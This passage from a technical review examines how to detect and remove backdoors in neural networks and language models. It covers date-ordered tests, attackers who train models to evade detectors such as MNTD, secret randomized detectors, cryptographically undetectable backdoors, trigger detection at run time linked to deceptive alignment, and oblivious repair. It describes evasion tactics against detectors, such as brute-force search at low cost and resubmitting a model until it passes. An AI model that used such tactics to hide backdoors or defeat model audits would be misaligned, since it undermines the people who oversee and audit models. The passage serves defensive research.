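In another test, each fine-tuned model wrote a report of 200 to 300 words on how its behaviour had changed. The reports were much better with either kind of adapter than without one. New categories were harder than new models in this test, so it isn't clear which is generally harder.

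All these results come from few models. Qwen had 99 training models and Gemma had 73, which left only about ten test models for each. Yoshida and colleagues' margins of error account for differences between training runs, but not for which models happened to be in the test set.

Their adapters also learned from unplanned changes, so the results don't show how much worse an adapter trained only on implanted behaviours would perform on unplanned ones. A laboratory that expects accidental changes could include ordinary fine-tunes in its training set, as they did. Labelling these takes more work, because the researchers have to measure what changed instead of choosing it in advance.

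### Tests ordered by date

A developer can estimate how well a tool will work on future models by fitting it on models released before some past date and testing it on later ones. Epstein, Jain and colleagues did this for detectors of generated images in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023). They ordered well-known generators by release date, trained on the earliest ones and tested on those that came next.

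Reese and colleagues also ran a test of this kind when they tried detectors from three TrojAI image rounds on models from the other rounds. The rounds date from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, so only six months separated the first from the last. The two best teams' August detectors carried over only a little to the December models. One of these teams had several December detectors that still did well on the older August models, but none that did well on the newer February ones.

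This asymmetry makes sense because by December the team had already worked with the August models. A test on older models is therefore too easy, even if the developer leaves them out of the training set. But the organizers also meant each round to be harder than the one before, so time alone doesn't explain the drop on newer models.

Sometimes an old detector can't examine a new model at all. When the evaluators tried to run earlier detectors on the September 2022 models, the detectors couldn't load them because of an update to PyTorch, the software library that both relied on.

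Even when models are ordered by date, the test models may closely resemble the training models. A detector trained on last month's Qwen derivatives will probably have seen models similar to this month's. Holding out whole families avoids this problem but ignores release dates. A detector might train on models from 2026 and then be tested on a held-out family from 2024, whose methods other developers have since copied. The fairest test uses only models that came out after every training model and belong to families with no earlier members.

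Few models meet both conditions. If the laboratory ordered its six families by release date, it could fit the detector on the first and test it on the second, then fit it on the first two and test it on the third, and so on, for a total of five tests. Even if the detector passed all five, the tests were independent, and future tests were like past ones, its failure rate on the next new family could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

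The laboratory's detector would also benefit from hindsight, because a developer who designs one today already knows which ideas worked on last year's models. The only way to avoid this is to freeze the detector and wait for new models. If a really new family appeared every two months, the 29 passes in a row needed to rule out a 10% failure rate would take nearly five years.

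## Models built to defeat the tool

A failure rate of 1% doesn't stop an attacker from finding a model on which the detector fails and releasing it.

Suppose the laboratory's detector misses 1% of backdoored models and an attacker can run a copy of it. If the attacker builds backdoored models with randomly chosen settings and tests each one, the chance that at least one evades the detector is 63% after 100 models and 95% after 299. The laboratory also needs 299 tests to rule out a 1% miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.1%, both need about 2,995 models. Goel, Kim and colleagues reported a cost of 1.6 cents per copy for fine-tuning a small language model, and at that price 2,995 models would cost the attacker about $48.

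The bounds for a changed distribution don't help here. An attacker who releases only the 1% of models under P that the detector misses makes those models 100 times as common, so the ratio bound is 100 × 1%, or 100%.

A capable attacker would train models specifically to evade the tool. Xu and colleagues tested the detector MNTD against an attacker who knew every detail of it and trained backdoored models to look clean to it. These models always evaded detection, their backdoors still worked, and their loss of accuracy was negligible.

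### The order of moves

We can treat this as a game in which the laboratory chooses a detector and the attacker chooses a model. The result depends on who moves first and what each side knows. Suppose there are ten kinds of backdoor and ten detectors. Each detector misses a different kind and catches the other nine, and the laboratory has time to run only one.

| What happens | Backdoors caught |
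|---|---|
| The laboratory announces its detector, then the attacker builds a model | 0% |
| The laboratory picks a detector at random and keeps the choice secret | 90% |
| The attacker releases a model, and the laboratory learns which kind of backdoor to look for | 100% |

The detectors are equally good in all three cases. Running all ten would catch everything, but if each falsely flagged 5% of clean models, independently of the others, about 40% of clean models would be flagged by at least one.

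A laboratory that publishes its detector is in the first row. The TrojAI results mostly describe an attacker who ignores the detector, because a program chose the backdoors at random. They can't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who had studied them.

### Covering every model in a stated set

One way to get a guarantee against an attacker who moves last is to make it hold for every model in some set, so that the attacker's choice doesn't matter. The laboratory would need a cover, a collection of tested models such that every model in the set is close to one of them.

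Suppose the laboratory describes each backdoored model by a few settings, such as the trigger's size and transparency, each scaled from 0 to 1. The detector flags any model with a suspicion score of 0.5 or more, and changing every setting by up to 0.1 can't change the score by more than 0.1. If every tested model scores at least 0.6, and every model in the set is within 0.1 of a tested one on each setting, then the detector flags them all. This guarantee doesn't depend on P, γ or δ.

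Each tested model covers a range of 0.2 on each setting, so five are enough for one setting, 25 for two and 5^d for d settings:

| Settings | Models needed to be within 0.1 | Within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 10^20 |

The laboratory's 60 models could cover two settings but not three. However, testing 59 random models without a failure rules out a failure rate of 5% or more for any number of settings, because a rate below 5% still allows some failures.

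The guarantee also rests on two assumptions that are hard to meet. First, the laboratory has to prove that the score changes slowly, because tests at a few points can't exclude a sudden drop between them. Second, the settings have to determine the model, but two training runs with identical settings and different starting weights produce different models. Covering the weights instead of the settings is infeasible. Even if a platform accepted only small adapters for one approved base model, an adapter with just 100 weights would require 5^100 tested models, a number with 70 digits.

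The distance that Dwork and colleagues use could give a much smaller cover, because it counts only differences between models that affect at least one relevant candidate tool. If every model in the set is within α of at least one of k reference models, a tool with an error below τ − α on all k has an error of at most τ on every model in the set. But an attacker has an incentive to build a model that is far from all k reference models.

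### Keeping part of the detector secret

Xu and colleagues also built a robust version of MNTD, which follows the second row of the game. They give the classifier random weights, leave it untrained, and use the training models only to tune the inputs that the detector feeds to each target. The attacker may know the whole method but not the weights, and so has to develop the attack against a different random classifier.

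Across nine combinations of task and backdoor type, the robust version's AUC ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1.00 without an attack and from 0.76 to 0.97 under attack. The average fell from 0.96 to 0.89. The largest drop was on handwritten digits with a blended trigger, from 0.995 to 0.82. The robust version still did far better than the ordinary version, which the attacker always defeated. But Xu and colleagues tested one kind of attack and don't prove that the robust version would withstand a better one.

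Keeping the detector secret requires no extra training models. The laboratory can reuse the same models and refit the detector with new random numbers for each task, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Building the models is the slow part, and training the ordinary classifier on the handwritten-digit models took only about two minutes.

The secret can still leak if the laboratory lets people submit models repeatedly and reports each verdict, because the verdicts reveal something about the random numbers. Changing the numbers after every submission prevents this, but it gives a backdoored model a new chance to pass each time. If a fresh detector catches a certain backdoored model 90% of the time, and the attempts are independent, someone who submits it 22 times has a 90% chance of passing at least once. The laboratory therefore also has to limit resubmissions or treat a single alarm as final.

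Yang and colleagues tested ARCGEN against an adversary who knew the whole detector, including its tuned inputs. ARCGEN's AUC fell but overall stayed above MNTD's under the same kind of attack, although in one test on the simplest architecture, ARCGEN's AUC was about 0.54 and MNTD's about 0.63. In a separate experiment on 15 models, an attempt to make backdoors look different in each architecture stopped the backdoors from working. This suggests that trying to evade the detector can disable the backdoor, though 15 models can't show that this would happen to every attacker.

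### Adding known attacks to the training set

The obvious response to a successful attack is to build models with it, add them to the training set and refit the detector. P then includes the attack, and the laboratory can test the new detector on fresh models built the same way to put an upper bound on its miss rate for that attack.

Training on varied backdoors can also help a detector catch types of attack that were not in its training set. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD only on models whose makers had poisoned the training data with examples that had triggers and false labels. They then tested it on backdoors that attackers had written directly into the weights, and on backdoors already in a base model before the user fine-tuned it. The AUC was between 0.93 and nearly 1.00 on digits and small photographs. A version trained only on clean models did no better than chance in three of the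 four tests. The second type of attack appeared after Xu and colleagues first proposed their method, so they couldn't have designed the detector around it.

Yet an informed attacker always defeated this same detector. The new attacks were unfamiliar, but their inventors had not designed them to evade MNTD. Its success against them is evidence of how it will do against similar attacks, but little evidence of how it will do against an attacker who studies the refitted detector before designing an attack.

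As with architectures, the sample size for a claim about new attacks is the number of attacks in the training set, however many models the laboratory builds with each. Each round of retraining may still make the next attack harder, which is useful even without a guarantee.

### What no efficient test can find

For some backdoors, more training models can't help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish certain backdoored models from clean ones. A detector fitted on a million models is still an efficient test, so the result applies to it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to some deep networks for which even unlimited computing power would not be enough to detect the backdoor.

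These results prove that such backdoors can exist, but the laboratory may never encounter one. A detector can still be useful against ordinary backdoors, though claiming that it catches every possible backdoor would contradict the theorem, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false.

A more recent result favours the defender. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data, as most backdoors in research on language models do. The model has to learn the rule for recognizing triggers from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples of the same kind could learn it by running the same training procedure. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient learner.

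Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models learned an easy secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a much harder rule, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

It is a large assumption that the defender has labelled triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko's defender had to find the triggers by trigger inversion. When the rule required one or two particular words, inversion worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight words it took roughly three times as many examples, and for ten words most runs never reached 95% accuracy. The theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, so the laboratory can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

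### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job because of the limits on checking whole models. Their defender watches a model in use and has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model from a fixed class.
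2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to decide which.

The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose every model in the class outputs "yes" for exactly one input. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original, they could choose the model that outputs "yes" for the trigger, then have the backdoored model output "yes" for some other random input instead. Whichever model the defender received, they would nearly always see a "yes" for one random input and a "no" for the input they were given, so they could do little better than guess.

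If the steps happen in the right order, a defender with unlimited computing power fails with a probability of order VC × ε, where VC is the VC dimension of the class of models, not of the tool. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model, fits a new model to the labeled sample, and compares the two models' answers on the input being checked. The backdoor changes so few answers that the sample will probably contain none of the changed ones. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

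The proof limits the chance of failure to at most about 15 × VC × ε, where VC is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. For a VC dimension of 10, it guarantees a failure rate of at most 5% only if the backdoor changes no more than one answer in 3,000. For linear classifiers of 4,096 numbers, the limit is about one in 1.2 million. The method needs no training models, because all its data come from the suspect model.

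The general method takes too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues prove that whenever an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models, an efficient defence exists too. The reverse isn't true, and a defence can be much faster than learning. Their example is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about an input.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points and the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. Fewer than 0.05% of inputs need more than 20 questions. If a backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 2^40 (about a trillion), the trigger must need more than 20 questions in either the original tree or the backdoored one. It very rarely does in the original, because the trigger is chosen at random. A defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any input that needs more than 20 questions. This wrongly flags less than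 0.05% of ordinary inputs and misses the trigger equally rarely.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which includes circuits that can hide how a model computes its answers.

They are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively in training and differently elsewhere. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in deceptive alignment isn't drawn at random. They are also wary of defences that learn a new model, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They prefer defences that inspect how the model reached its answer, like the one for decision trees, but they have few examples.

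### Repairing a model without checking it

The laboratory might not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can remove any that exist. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. In their game, nature chooses the task, and the attacker chooses the model and the input to corrupt. This reverses the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chooses the task and the input is random.

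Suppose the correct answer is nearly a linear function of n input numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The defender runs the model on both points and extends the straight line between the two answers to the original input, then repeats this several times and takes the median result. An attacker can corrupt every answer near the chosen input, but corrupting the answers to many ordinary inputs would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy.

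If the model is badly wrong on 1% of inputs, each repetition has at most a 2% chance of using a bad point. With 11 repetitions, the chance that a majority use one is less than one in 30 million. The number of repetitions doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no labelled data for the repair.

However, small errors grow when the defender extends the line. For n = 100, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the model is within 0.0005 units on nearly all inputs. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless. A third handles polynomials, but its errors can grow much faster.

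Goldwasser and colleagues can also rebuild a whole model when a limited number of strong patterns determine the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. They use the suspect model to find which patterns matter and trusted data to set their weights. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to essentially the same rebuilt model, so the attacker has almost no influence on it.

These methods need no training models, and they work even on backdoors that no efficient test can find. They mainly require the model to be accurate and the task to have a suitable structure. The laboratory can check accuracy on trusted data, but it usually has to assume the structure. Some assumption about structure is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for tasks in general, repair using only a model's answers can't take substantially fewer resources than training a new model from scratch.

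Xu and colleagues argue that detection should come before repair, because most models are clean, and repairing a clean model wastes computing power and can make it much less accurate. That objection applies to the practical repair methods of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues' methods come with accuracy guarantees, but only for tasks much simpler than recognizing traffic signs or answering questions. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world tasks have enough structure for this kind of repair.
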